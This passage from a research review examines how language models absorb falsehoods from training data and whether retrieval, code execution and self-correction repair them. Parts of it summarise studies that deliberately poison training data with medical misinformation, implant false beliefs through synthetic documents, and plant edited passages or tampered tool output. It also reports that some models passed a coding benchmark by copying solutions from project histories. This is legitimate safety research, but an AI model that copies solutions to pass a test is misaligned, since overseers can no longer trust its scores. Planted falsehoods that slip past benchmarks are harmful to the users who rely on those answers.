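A document's reliability can also affect how much a model learns from it. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) tested this by training a model with 2.8 billion parameters on statements that linked famous people to random aliases. Each statement began with one of two meaningless tags. Statements with one tag always matched the questions and answers elsewhere in the training set, so an alias for Cleopatra went with the answer "queen", while statements with the other tag never did.

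Krasheninnikov and colleagues then trained the model on new statements with both tags, but without any questions or answers to show which were right. The model later answered questions about the new aliases better when the statement had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but consistent across 20 runs, and in models of different sizes it became noticeable at about 1 billion parameters. They call this *implicit meta-learning*, because ordinary training had changed how the model learned from later text.

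One result doesn't fit a simple account of learned trust. When the researchers asked the model directly for the name behind an alias, it did better if the statement about that alias had a new tag than if it had the reliable one. They couldn't explain this, although the reliable tag did better when they combined the two training stages. They used only toy data and listed a test on real training text as future work.

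A model that learns reliability this way may still absorb the mistakes of good sources. When statements with the reliable tag were true 95% of the time, the model absorbed the false ones more than it absorbed true statements with the unreliable tag. The model also treated the tag as reliable because statements carrying it agreed with the rest of the training set. If most of the text on a topic repeats a misconception, a source that repeats it would look reliable by that standard, and a source that corrects it might not.

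### Repetition in continued training

Developers also update finished models by training them further on newer text, which may repeat a falsehood that the original training text contradicted. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) tested how further training affects facts a model has already learned. They continued training four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on 52 facts rewritten as news reports, forum posts, encyclopaedia entries and other kinds of text. A set share of the passages gave a false version of the fact, for example that hockey players hit a ball instead of a puck.

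When 10% of the passages contained false versions, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. At 50% the rate was 27% to 33%, and at 90% or more it exceeded 55% in every model. The largest model had the highest rate, about 64%, so being larger didn't help within this range. The share of unclear answers changed little, so the falsehood mostly replaced the right answer instead of just making the models less certain.

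The change usually came suddenly after a long period of stability. Early in training, the models could also produce an invented reason for the new answer. For example, models that had learned the wrong atomic number for helium could say that it has four protons. Their TruthfulQA scores mostly stayed about the same, so a developer who relied on that benchmark could miss the damage. The conditions were extreme, though. The new training text contained only the 52 facts, and further training eventually reduced some of the models' explanations to repetitive fragments.

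Krestnikov found a similar dependence on frequency in models trained from scratch. When 60% of the solutions followed a coherent false rule, the smallest models favoured it in 72% of comparisons. When 80% did, they favoured it in 90%. Random errors had less effect, even when they outnumbered correct solutions. With four random errors for every correct solution, models with 86 million parameters still assigned the correct one 36% of the probability, where 20% would indicate no preference.

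False training text can have a weaker effect when a model has to use the false fact in another task than when it is asked about the fact directly. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false documents about capital cities. At the dose of 1,000, the models chose the planted answer to direct questions at least 95.8% of the time. In a card game that depended on the same facts, they made false choices only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than models trained on true documents. Tian and Rizoiu also trained models on misleading Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Some of these models no longer gave the posts' inflated number of arrests but still claimed that people had been arrested for arson, so correcting a figure may not remove the false story that came with it.

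A model can sometimes learn a falsehood that most of its training documents don't repeat. Research on deliberate poisoning, which Krestnikov cites, indicates that a small number of planted documents can influence a model. Obscure topics are probably the most vulnerable, because few other documents contradict the planted ones.

### Errors likely to survive training

Training probably removes many misprints, arithmetic slips and one-off confusions on topics that many people have written about, since the right answer only has to be more common than any single wrong one. It is much less likely to remove a falsehood that many writers repeat in the same form, such as the claim that Edison invented the light bulb. Outdated facts are hard to remove for the same reason, because nearly every document written before the change agrees on them. If a model has learned which sources are reliable, this may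 help when a falsehood comes mainly from sources that are often wrong, but it is unlikely to help when textbooks and encyclopaedias repeat it too.

This is an extrapolation from small models and artificial data, and none of these experiments tracked a known misconception through the full training of a leading model. It is consistent with a 2021 warning by Lin and colleagues that scaling up models would not by itself stop them from imitating falsehoods, although later models have done much better on the group's benchmark.

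## Does retrieved evidence correct what a model learned wrongly?

Having a model look things up is one way to address popular falsehoods that may remain after training. Retrieval corrects many wrong answers when it supplies a relevant and accurate passage, but it also makes some right answers wrong.

### How a falsehood can survive a search

Suppose a model has wrongly learned that Thomas Edison invented the light bulb, and a user asks what gave him the idea. If the system searches for "Edison inspiration for inventing the light bulb", the query assumes that he invented it, and the pages that match it best will tend to assume the same. A search for electric lamps before Edison would find much better evidence, but the model is unlikely to write that query unless it already rates the story as doubtful.

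Some systems also let the model decide whether to search. *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Yalavarthi, 2026) describes one such system, FLARE, which uses the model's confidence in what it is writing to decide when to retrieve. *When Context Misleads* (Jin, Yang and Chen, 2026) adds that FLARE bases its retrieval on the text it expects to write next. Relying on confidence makes sense for gaps in knowledge, because a model that is guessing should be less confident. But a model repeating a popular misconception may be very confident and never search. If it does search, its false draft guides the query.

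The search component then ranks the documents in its collection by how well they match the query, so a false document can rank highly. If fifty pages repeat the Edison story and two correct it, the top five results may all repeat it.

Many systems add a step that discards poor results. In Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation (CRAG), a small model scores each retrieved passage for relevance to the question. If any passage scores above an upper threshold, the system keeps the most relevant parts of the retrieved passages. If every passage scores below a lower threshold, it discards them all and searches the web. Otherwise, it combines both sources. Yalavarthi rebuilt CRAG from free components and tested it on 1,385 questions about obscure subjects from the PopQA dataset. The rebuilt system answered 54.4% correctly, compared with 51.4% for a system that used the top search result unfiltered.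 Both figures come from a single run.

Yalavarthi also examined which words most affected the filter's scores in nine examples, and found that the filter mostly checked whether the names in the question appeared in the passage. A passage that names Edison and the light bulb would presumably pass whether it repeated the legend or debunked it. Nine examples is a small sample, but some of the system's failures fit this explanation. On questions about people's religion, the filter usually accepted at least one passage, yet the system answered only 5.0% correctly. The filter also gave a low score to an accurate document about who directed *Titanic*, probably because its training had included few film titles.

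When the model writes an answer from the surviving passages, it can still ignore a correct one. Jin and colleagues cite RAGTruth, a collection of nearly 18,000 answers from retrieval systems, in which false statements remained common.

### When retrieval raises accuracy

The accuracy with retrieval follows from the accuracy without it, a, the correction rate, c, and the overturn rate, h:

a(1 − h) + (1 − a)c

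Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly without retrieval. If retrieved evidence corrects 60% of its wrong answers and makes 5% of its right answers wrong, accuracy rises to 84.5%. If the evidence corrects only 20% of the wrong answers and makes 25% of the right ones wrong, accuracy falls to 58.5%.

Retrieval improves accuracy only if c/h is greater than a/(1 − a), where a is the model's accuracy without retrieval, c is the share of its wrong answers that retrieval corrects, and h is the share of its right answers that retrieval overturns. The correction rate must be more than 2.3 times the overturn rate for a model that is right 70% of the time, and more than 19 times for one that is right 95% of the time. Even if retrieval corrected all of the stronger model's mistakes, overturning 6% of its right answers would lower its accuracy.

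Both rates also depend on what the search finds. *ERA* (Shin, Cha and colleagues, 2026) divides questions into four groups, by whether the model can answer from memory and whether the retrieved passages contain the answer. If both hold the answer, the model should give it. If only memory holds it, the model should ignore the passages, which can only do harm. If only the passages hold it, the model should follow them, and if neither does, it should say that it doesn't know.

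Shin and colleagues test whether a model can answer from memory by asking it the same question several times and counting how often it is right. By this test, a model that gives the same popular falsehood every time and a model that guesses a new date on each attempt both count as unable to answer from memory. The two may respond very differently to a correct passage, so a correction rate averaged over both is weak evidence about inherited errors.

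### Scores with and without documents

*RAG-Stress* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen systems with and without documents. The researchers switched off live search and gave every system the same prepared passages, including one that supported the right answer. Because this skips the query and search steps, the results measure how much a good passage helps once a system has it. The table gives results for some of the systems on 1,000 English-language questions from US medical licensing exams.

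| Model | No documents | Correct passage, told to put documents first | Correct passage, told it may prefer its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 91.2% | 96.8% | 95.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.5% | 96.2% | 88.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 87.1% | 92.1% | 91.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 88.9% | 86.3% | 84.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.2% | 86.3% | 83.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 58.3% | 76.6% | 78.9% |

The two small models at the bottom gained the most, as the formula would suggest, because they had more wrong answers to fix. GPT-5.6's errors also fell, from 8.8% to 3.2% under the stricter instruction. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro did worse with a correct passage than with none. It must have lost at least 2.9% of its right answers under the stricter instruction and 5.3% under the looser one. Some of these losses may be scoring mistakes, since a program marked the answers by matching text. Its marks matched those of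 human markers on 94.2% of a sample of 450.

Like most factuality benchmarks, the exams don't separate inherited errors from other mistakes. PopQA's obscure questions probably test mainly for missing facts, because few people have written anything, true or false, about their subjects.

A smaller experiment by Zhou and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B on 500 trivia questions. When given accurate passages, Llama corrected 71% of its wrong answers and Qwen corrected 73%. Based on the published counts, Llama also changed about 14% of its right answers to wrong ones, and Qwen about 12%. The scoring required an exact match, so some of these may have been right answers in different words. Using these rates, the formula gives an increase in accuracy from 67.6% to about 81% for Llama and from 51.8% to about 81% for Qwen.

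Zhou and colleagues then edited the passages to support a wrong answer, and the models switched to that answer on 58% and 59% of the questions they had got right from memory. They warn against subtracting overturn rates from correction rates, because the two apply to different questions. The formula accounts for this by weighting each rate by its share of the questions, and accurate and false passages can be counted separately. If false passages never correct a wrong answer, retrieval would lower Llama's accuracy once more than about a quarter of the passages were false. For Qwen, which had fewer right answers to lose, the threshold is about half. These are rough estimates for two small models, but they show that retrieval can still improve accuracy when some of the passages are false.

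### When a document contradicts the model

In 2021, Longpre and colleagues studied cases where a document and a model's learned knowledge conflict over names. According to a summary by Jin and colleagues, ClashEval (2024) found that models can adopt false content from a document even when their own knowledge is correct.

In their main experiment, Zhou and colleagues measured how often this happens in newer systems. For each system, they kept only the questions it had answered correctly without documents. They then changed one statement in the supporting passage so that it pointed to a particular wrong answer, and counted how often the system gave that answer. They tested two instructions, one to treat the documents as the main source of truth even if they seemed mistaken, and the other to prefer the system's own knowledge if the documents conflicted with well-known facts. The table shows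 how often each group of systems switched to the planted answer.

| Systems | Trivia, documents first | Trivia, own knowledge allowed | Medical exam, documents first | Medical exam, own knowledge allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven large models used through an API | 21.9% | 9.8% | 24.0% | 11.1% |
| Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters | 37.0% | 24.5% | 40.3% | 23.4% |
| Four models trained to use search | 48.0% | 37.6% | 49.9% | 40.1% |

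Claude Opus 4.6 was the most resistant on trivia, changing its answer on about 16% of questions under the stricter instruction and 6% under the looser one. The models trained to use search were the least resistant. This might be a side effect of rewarding a model for relying on what it finds, but these models also differ from the others in other respects, so the comparison doesn't establish the cause. The false statement tended to be more effective at the end of the passage. Human reviewers judged that 88.1% of 1,000 sampled edits met all the requirements, including being fluent and supporting the wrong answer. The gap between the two instructions was slightly larger on those edits alone.

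All of these switches are imported errors. Correcting an inherited error requires the opposite switch, from a wrong answer to a right one in the document. In the experiment with two small models, the stricter instruction to trust the documents led the models to give up more right answers but did not detectably increase corrections. The overturn rate rose by 14.0 percentage points for Llama and 9.7 for Qwen, while the correction rate changed by −2.1 and 0.1 points, neither clearly different from zero.

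The looser instruction also has a problem with misconceptions. Under it, the model should keep its answer when the document conflicts with well-known facts, but a popular misconception repeated thousands of times in the training data is hard for the model to tell from a well-known fact. The trivia experiment wouldn't necessarily reveal this problem, because many of the wrong answers may have come from gaps in what the models had memorised.

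Jin and colleagues propose a more elaborate way to settle conflicts, called Intent-Guided Decoding, which changes the probabilities of the next token as the model writes. The model produces three sets of probabilities: one from the user's ordinary prompt, one from an instruction to follow the passage, and one from memory alone. The method combines them as

p(final) ∝ p(ordinary) × (p(passage) / p(memory))^λ

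A positive λ moves the answer towards the passage, and a negative λ moves it towards memory. Suppose the ordinary prompt gives the passage's answer 60% and the remembered answer 40%. The passage-following version gives them 90% and 10%, and the memory version gives them 10% and 90%. With λ = −0.5, the passage's answer falls to 14% and the remembered answer rises to 86%.

The method sets λ based on how much the passage and memory disagree, how confident each version is, and whether the user asked for the truth or for a faithful reading of the document. It skips this process and gives the remembered answer if three memory-only prompts produce sufficiently similar answers, the memory version assigns the remembered answer at least three times the probability of the passage's answer, and the ordinary prompt doesn't favor the passage's answer.

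On tests with misleading passages, the method beat ordinary retrieval by up to 65.4 percentage points. Those tests pair a false passage with a true answer from general knowledge, so a method that favours answers the model recalls consistently should do well on them. But a model can also give consistent, confident answers based on a misconception inherited from its training data. If it answers "Edison" to all three memory prompts, the shortcut could restore that answer even when the passage correctly contradicts it.

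Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Parameters vs. Context*, instead train models to choose between memory and documents. They found that with ordinary retrieval, false or irrelevant passages could make a model perform worse than it did with no passages. Their method, TRACE, has models debate questions with known answers. It labels each example by whether memory, the passage or both supported the right answer, then trains the model to give right answers and avoid wrong ones from the debate.

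Huang and colleagues report that this made models more robust to misleading passages. Unlike the prompting methods, the training also includes examples in which the model's own answer was wrong and the document was right. It is harder to say whether a model trained this way would accept corrections to misconceptions outside its training examples, because there it has no label showing which source to trust.

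### Medical falsehoods planted in training data

In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Alber and colleagues planted medical misinformation in training data, so they knew the source of the resulting errors. NYU Langone, the team's medical centre, reports that replacing as little as 0.001% of the data with misinformation significantly increased the risk of harmful medical answers.

As in the experiment by Churina and colleagues, the damage didn't show up in benchmark scores. According to TechSpot, the affected models performed about as well as unaffected ones on all five medical benchmarks.

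TechSpot reports that changing the prompts and giving the models further training on instructions failed to remove the effect, and Hackaday's *Examining the Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Data Poisoning* (2025) reports that adding retrieval failed too. This is the most direct evidence here that retrieval can fail to correct errors known to come from training data. Retrieval might still work with different documents, or with stronger models that make better use of the same ones.

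A more successful method checked the model's answers against a *knowledge graph*, a database of relationships such as which drug treats which disease. A program picks out the medical terms in an answer, checks the claims linking them against a biomedical graph, and flags any claim it can't verify. Hackaday describes a test on 1,000 random passages, and NYU Langone reports that the program caught 91.9% of the harmful passages.

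Sensitivity doesn't measure false alarms, which could matter a lot when harmful answers are rare. Suppose 5% of answers are harmful and the check wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it would catch 46 of the 50 harmful ones but also flag 95 harmless ones, so about two thirds of its warnings would be mistaken. The 10% is hypothetical, but some false alarms are likely because a true claim can be missing from the graph, as a claim about a new treatment might be.

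The graph check also differs from retrieval in that it only flags errors. It can stop a false answer from reaching a patient, but it doesn't supply the right one, so it doesn't raise the correction rate by itself. Its advantage is that the final comparison takes place outside the model. With retrieval, the model that learned the falsehood also interprets the documents, which may be why the graph worked better.

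### How well planted beliefs withstand a challenge

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how firmly a model holds a planted falsehood. They trained Llama 3.3 70B separately on each of 24 false claims, using documents that treated the claim as true. The claims ranged from plausible to absurd. Some concerned events after the model's original training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025. Others contradicted recent events covered in that data. Some were technical falsehoods that sound reasonable, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air. The most extreme contradicted basic knowledge, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

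For comparison, they gave the original model the false claims in a prompt. They had another model write 20 prompts for each claim, each as convincing as possible, and used the most effective one. At first the two approaches looked similar, since both the trained and the prompted models used the false claims in practical tasks, except for many of the absurd ones.

The trained and prompted models responded differently when the researchers challenged them. In one test, the researchers told the models that their recent training had contained something false and that they should answer from common sense and first principles. The trained models gave the false answer only slightly less often than before, while the prompted models gave it much less often. In another test, the researchers asked the models to find the errors in a text that repeated the planted claim. The trained models usually missed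 them unless the claim was absurd.

In the toughest challenge, a four-turn debate, Claude 4 Sonnet argued that the planted claim was false and pointed out contradictions that followed from it. The prompted models often gave up the claim, but the trained models mostly kept it, and some argued for it using supporting details from their training documents.

The absurd claims were less stable. A model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could still draw on correct physics to identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. This suggests that asking a model to criticise a claim can sometimes reveal an error that asking it to use the claim would not, at least when the claim contradicts the rest of what the model has learned.

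More reasoning made little difference. Slocum and colleagues planted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model designed to reason at length before answering, and tried four ways of making it reason longer, up to about 1,200 tokens. They told it to think critically and look for contradictions with other facts, but none of the four methods consistently reduced the false answers. In one example, Qwen had learned that bakers typically bake cakes at 450°F. Its reasoning included the usual advice of 350°F, but its answer was still 450°F. Answers reached early in the reasoning rarely changed.

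The researchers also trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to tell true statements from false ones. For most claims except the absurd ones, the probe tended to classify the planted falsehood as true and the original fact as false. They then trained stricter probes on a smaller model specifically to separate planted falsehoods from truths. These caught most of the planted claims but missed all of those about events after the original training data, and three of the five that contradicted recent events. A developer who looked for inherited errors this way, without consulting any outside source, would do worst on the most plausible ones.

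Popular misconceptions resemble the planted claims that survived best in that many people find them plausible. But Slocum and colleagues gave the model 40,000 documents per claim after its original training, all supporting the falsehood. Most real misconceptions appear in training text alongside at least some corrections, so they may be less firmly embedded in models. Slocum and colleagues also found some evidence that larger models absorb planted claims at least as deeply as smaller ones.

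The debate experiment set a different task from that of Zhou and colleagues, so its results don't necessarily conflict with their finding that systems often dropped a right answer after reading one edited passage. Their systems gave a short answer with the passage available, under an instruction about whether to trust it. The models in the debate had to respond to several rounds of argument about a claim that their training had reinforced thousands of times. A model can follow a document when giving a short answer but fail to defend the document's content when challenged.

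*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) supports this reading. In its experiments, training models to accept whatever facts appeared in a marked part of the prompt worked better than simply stating the facts to an ordinary model, but the beliefs still didn't hold up under several rounds of pushback. They were weaker than those of 25 comparison models, each trained on 10,000 documents about a single false fact.

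A retrieved correction also reaches the model through its prompt. If true claims behave like false ones in this respect, a model might answer correctly while the document is in its input, then return to the learned falsehood when a user objects or when a new conversation starts without the document. Retrieval doesn't change the model's weights, so the system has to find the correction again each time the subject comes up.

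A system also has to recognise that a subject is relevant before it can look it up. In the study by Slocum and colleagues, planted claims affected answers to questions that never mentioned them. One test question asked for an estimate of bakeries' equipment maintenance budgets, which depend partly on how hot the ovens run. A system answering it would probably search for repair costs and oven lifespans, and would have no obvious reason to look up the temperature for baking a cake. The false 450°F could therefore affect the estimate even if every page the system retrieved was accurate.

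## Can calculation, code and formal proof settle a claim?

A verifier carries out a procedure, so the popularity of a wrong answer doesn't affect its result. A calculator, for example, gives 152,643 for 1,241 × 123 no matter how many web pages print a different number. The answer from a retrieved page or a second model depends on what people have written, so it may repeat the error being checked.

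Language models can reject simple algebra that a program has confirmed is correct. In *Beyond the Answer Key*, Mazdarani and Toxtli (2026) gave three open models worked solutions to equations such as 4x + 7 = 2x − 5 and asked whether every step was valid. The models accepted 92% to 98% of correct solutions that took the usual route. They rejected 76% to 85% of correct solutions that took an unusual route, such as doubling both sides first, although a program using exact arithmetic had confirmed every step. Taking the majority of seven answers from one model, GPT-OSS 20B, lowered its acceptance of these unusual solutions from 24% to 19%. The models seem to have judged partly by how familiar a solution looked. Larger models may well do better, but their verdicts would still be opinions rather than exact checks.

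### The checking loop

One of the false rules in Krestnikov's training sets turned 3(2x + 5) into 6x + 5. To check this rule, a model states the precise claim that the two expressions are equal for every x, then writes code to compute both for several values of x. A program called an interpreter runs the code. At x = 1, the first expression equals 21 and the second equals 11, so the model rejects the claim and revises its answer. Krestnikov's models showed no preference for the truth over consistent errors of this kind, but one calculation is enough to detect this error.

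Checking individual values of x can refute a claim about every x with a single mismatch, but no number of matches proves the claim. A formal proof can prove it. The model writes the claim and its proof in the language of a proof assistant such as Lean, and the software checks that each step follows from the assumptions and the rules of logic. If the claim concerns recorded data, the model writes a database query instead.

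*Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) describes how a model can repeat this loop within one answer. The model alternates between text and code. A sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs, returns the output or an error message and keeps earlier results for later code to use.

Only the execution happens outside the model. The model still has to state the claim, translate it and read the result. In *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured how much execution contributes by giving six models 1,113 problems in areas such as arithmetic, sorting and graph algorithms. The models answered 17.2% correctly when they reasoned in words, and 17.4% when they wrote a program and worked out its output themselves. When Python ran the same programs, 48.8% of the answers were correct, so nearly all the gain came from running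 the code.

Python executes programs reliably, so most of the remaining failures in these tests presumably came from errors in translating the problem into a program.

### Self-correction without a tool

In 2023, several research groups reported that models could improve their answers by reviewing them. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that some of these experiments had used the true answers to decide when to stop revising. They repeated the procedure with and without access to the true answers. A model answered a question, then reviewed its answer for problems and answered again, up to twice. The table shows accuracy on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA).

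| Model and test | First answer | Reviewed, stopping once correct | Reviewed twice, without outside help |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, mathematics | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, everyday knowledge | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, mathematics | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, everyday knowledge | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

Stopping once the answer is correct prevents the model from overturning correct answers, so accuracy can't fall. It also lets the model rule out each wrong answer it has tried. CommonSenseQA offers five options, so guessing among the remaining ones would correct half of the wrong answers in two more attempts. GPT-3.5 corrected about 57%, which isn't much better.

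When the models reviewed their answers without being given the true ones, accuracy fell in every row. Huang and colleagues tried other wordings of the review request, but none helped. They concluded that the models couldn't judge whether their own reasoning was correct. GPT-3.5's accuracy on everyday knowledge probably fell so much because it was asked to find problems, and the wrong options were plausible enough for it to switch from a right answer.

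### Self-correction with a tool

In *CRITIC*, Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023) added tools to the review. For mathematics, the model wrote a Python program, and the interpreter returned an error message or the computed answer. The model then used this feedback to criticise and rewrite its program, up to four times. For comparison, the researchers had models revise their programs without the interpreter's feedback.

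| Model and test | First program | Revised with feedback | Revised without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, GSM8K | 72.5% | 78.2% | 77.0% |
| ChatGPT, simple word problems (SVAMP) | 82.0% | 83.3% | 82.0% |
| ChatGPT, problems with tables (TabMWP) | 75.0% | 89.0% | 87.0% |
| Text-davinci-003, GSM8K | 70.1% | 72.2% | 68.3% |
| Text-davinci-003, SVAMP | 84.0% | 80.7% | 80.7% |
| Text-davinci-003, TabMWP | 64.6% | 87.6% | 84.9% |

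Gou and colleagues emphasise the importance of outside feedback, but in these mathematics tests much of the gain came from revision alone. Feedback added between 0 and 3.9 points, and on one test revision lowered scores with or without it. This is probably because the interpreter can report a crash but doesn't check whether a program fits the question. A program that adds two prices when it should subtract them still runs and returns a number.

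Testing the program's behaviour gives better feedback. If a problem specifies the required outputs for certain inputs, the interpreter can compare the program's outputs with them. Huang and colleagues call code execution a "perfect verifier" in this situation, provided the description makes the intended behaviour clear.

### Later results on self-correction

Newer experiments only partly support the pessimism of 2023. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on about 100 questions from each test and averaged the results over multiple models. Reflexion, a method designed for outside feedback, lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 18.8 points without tools and raised it by 3.4 points with them. But Self-Refine, which uses no tools, raised it by 5.3 points. CRITIC lowered it by 9.0 points, so its earlier gains don't seem to carry over reliably.

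Self-Refine's improvement on GSM8K may come from making up for a poor first prompt rather than from correcting errors, a problem Huang and colleagues had warned about. Telling the models to reason step by step raised their scores by 5.5 points without any review. On the harder MATH test, however, step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy by 2.5 points and Self-Refine raised it by 6.7, so some gains from unaided review seem real. DeepSeek-V3, which Tie and colleagues class as a reasoning model, stayed close to its original accuracy on most tests.

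*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports that even models without special training in reasoning often recovered from errors that someone else had inserted into their reasoning. Inserted errors may be easy to detect because they conflict with what the model would have written, which is not true of errors inherited from training data.

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that two weaker models corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one did, and proposed that stronger models make "deeper" errors. The difference may be partly a selection effect, since the problems a stronger model gets wrong are harder on average. Either way, a correction rate measured on a weak model may overestimate the rate for a strong one.

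Tools don't remove every error. In *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025), models predicted what programs would do, and giving them tools fixed 58% of the failures caused by miscalculation.

### When the model and the tool disagree

A correct result from a tool helps only if the model uses it. In *When to Trust Tools?*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied models trained to use a Python interpreter while solving mathematics problems. One problem was to find the square of the shortest distance from the origin to the curve y = ½x² − 9. The tool correctly returned 17, but the model answered 18 from its own reasoning. For each of four models, on each of four tests, at least 15% of errors occurred when the model ignored a correct tool result.

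One method uses the probabilities that a model assigned to its own code while writing it. If they were high, the system prompts the model to use the code's result, and otherwise to reconsider. This raised average accuracy by 4.1 to 7.5 points. It may work less well on errors inherited from training data, because a model can assign equally high probabilities to code that contains a familiar misconception.

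Models also accept wrong results from tools. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) secretly altered the output of a code interpreter, changing each number by 1% to 100% and reversing the sign in half of the problems. On arithmetic that the models could do correctly without the tool, they gave the altered answer 33.5% of the time on average. Rates ranged from 4.7% for Muse Glimmer to 60.2% for GPT-5.4 nano.

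The models' reasoning sometimes included doubts about the tool's result, or even the right number, but they still gave the user the wrong one. Instructions to verify results reduced the errors copied from the tool, with little loss of accuracy when the tool was correct. Real interpreters rarely get arithmetic wrong, so this danger is smaller in practice than in the experiment, but a bug in the model's own code can also produce a wrong number.

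### The coin that is "due" for tails

Someone who has seen five heads in a row may believe that tails is due. A program can test this by simulating six tosses a million times, drawing a new random number for each toss and calling it heads if the number is below 0.5. About 31,250 of the sequences should begin with five heads, and the share of those that end in tails should usually be within 0.6 percentage points of half. Counting shows that the exact share is half, because two of the 64 equally likely sequences begin with five heads and one of those two ends in tails.

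After five heads in a row, the share of heads can approach half without tails catching up. If the next 1,000 tosses split equally, the total is 505 heads in 1,005 tosses, or 50.2%, although heads is still five ahead. This refutes the usual reason for believing that tails is more likely after a run of heads, which is that tails must catch up for the shares to approach half.

But the simulation gives this result only because its author coded the tosses as independent, with a cut-off that stays at 0.5 whatever happened before. An author who believed that tails was due could have raised the chance of tails to 60% after five heads, and the simulation would have appeared to confirm the belief. A model that has inherited this error could repeat it when translating the claim into code.

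The simulation can check the inference that tails is no more likely after five heads if the tosses are fair and independent, but it can't check the premise that a particular coin is fair. Suppose one coin in 100 has two heads and the rest are fair. After five heads in a row, there is about a 24% chance that the coin has two heads and about a 62% chance that the next toss is heads. The real coin may then be more likely to land heads, which is the opposite of the original belief.

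Only evidence about the coin itself, such as an inspection or a long record of tosses, can test the premise. If a coin lands heads 51% of the time, it takes about 10,000 tosses for the expected surplus of heads to reach twice the typical random variation.

Formal proof has the same limit, since it shows that a conclusion follows from assumptions but not that the assumptions describe the world. A model can also mistranslate the user's claim into formal language. In Lean's natural numbers, which have no negatives, 3 − 5 equals 0. A model that doesn't account for this can prove a statement about subtraction that differs from the one the user meant, and Lean will accept the proof because it is valid.

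### Faulty tests and faulty records

Software tests can be wrong even when experts have reviewed them. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from real software projects. Given a description of a fault, a model changes the code, and hidden tests determine whether the change counts as correct. Three engineers independently reviewed each problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024.

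OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. OpenAI says at least 59.4% of these problems had tests that reject correct solutions, but elsewhere on the page it attributes the 59.4% to faults in the tests, the problem descriptions or both.

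In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a valid solution that used another name failed. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description. One description covered a single fault, while its tests covered three. OpenAI chose to audit problems that its model often failed, so the share of flawed problems across the whole benchmark is probably lower, but the ones it found alone make up about 16% of the benchmark.

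In a checking loop, such tests would raise the overturn rate, because they would reject right answers and the model would keep changing them. Tests can also be too lenient. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of its 731 tasks were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation. The most common fault human reviewers found was weak tests, which can let an incomplete solution pass and affected 9.4% of the benchmark.

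A model can also pass a sound test without working out the solution. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories. A copied solution may work just as well for the user, but passing the test that way is little evidence of the model's ability.

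Databases add another risk, because a query can run flawlessly on false records. If someone compiled a table of inventions from encyclopaedias that credit Edison with the light bulb, a query for the bulb's inventor will return "Edison". The table repeats the model's error because both came from the same kind of text. A database provides an independent check only if its entries come from somewhere else, such as measurements or original records.

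### Which inherited errors a calculation can reach

Calculation and proof can settle misconceptions about arithmetic and logic, such as the false algebra rule or the reasoning about the coin, once the claim has been translated correctly. Running a program can settle claims about how software behaves. For example, `round(2.5)` returns 2 in Python, although many people expect 3. A query can settle what a set of records contains, such as which month had the most rain at a weather station, but it can't show that the rain gauge worked.

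There is little direct evidence on inherited errors, even in these areas. The experiments with mathematics and code mostly measured slips, misunderstood problems and faulty programs. Lin and colleagues used multiplication errors as an example of mistakes that models don't copy from people. A high correction rate on such tests therefore doesn't show how often a model would check a misconception it held with high confidence.

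Most claims about history, medicine and society depend on premises that no calculation can supply. No program can work out who made the first electric lamp, whether a drug helps patients or whether a country has changed its drug laws. A program can recompute the statistics of a drug trial, but it needs the trial's data and can't check whether the doctors recorded them honestly.

Many people assume that if a test is 99% accurate, a patient who tests positive has a 99% chance of being ill. Suppose the test detects 99% of cases, wrongly flags 1% of healthy people, and screens for a disease that affects one person in 1,000. Among 100,000 people, it would correctly flag 99 and wrongly flag 999, so a positive result means only about a 9% chance of illness. The calculation corrects the inference, but it depends on the disease rate, which has to come from examining people.

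## Do images and sensor data correct beliefs learned from text?

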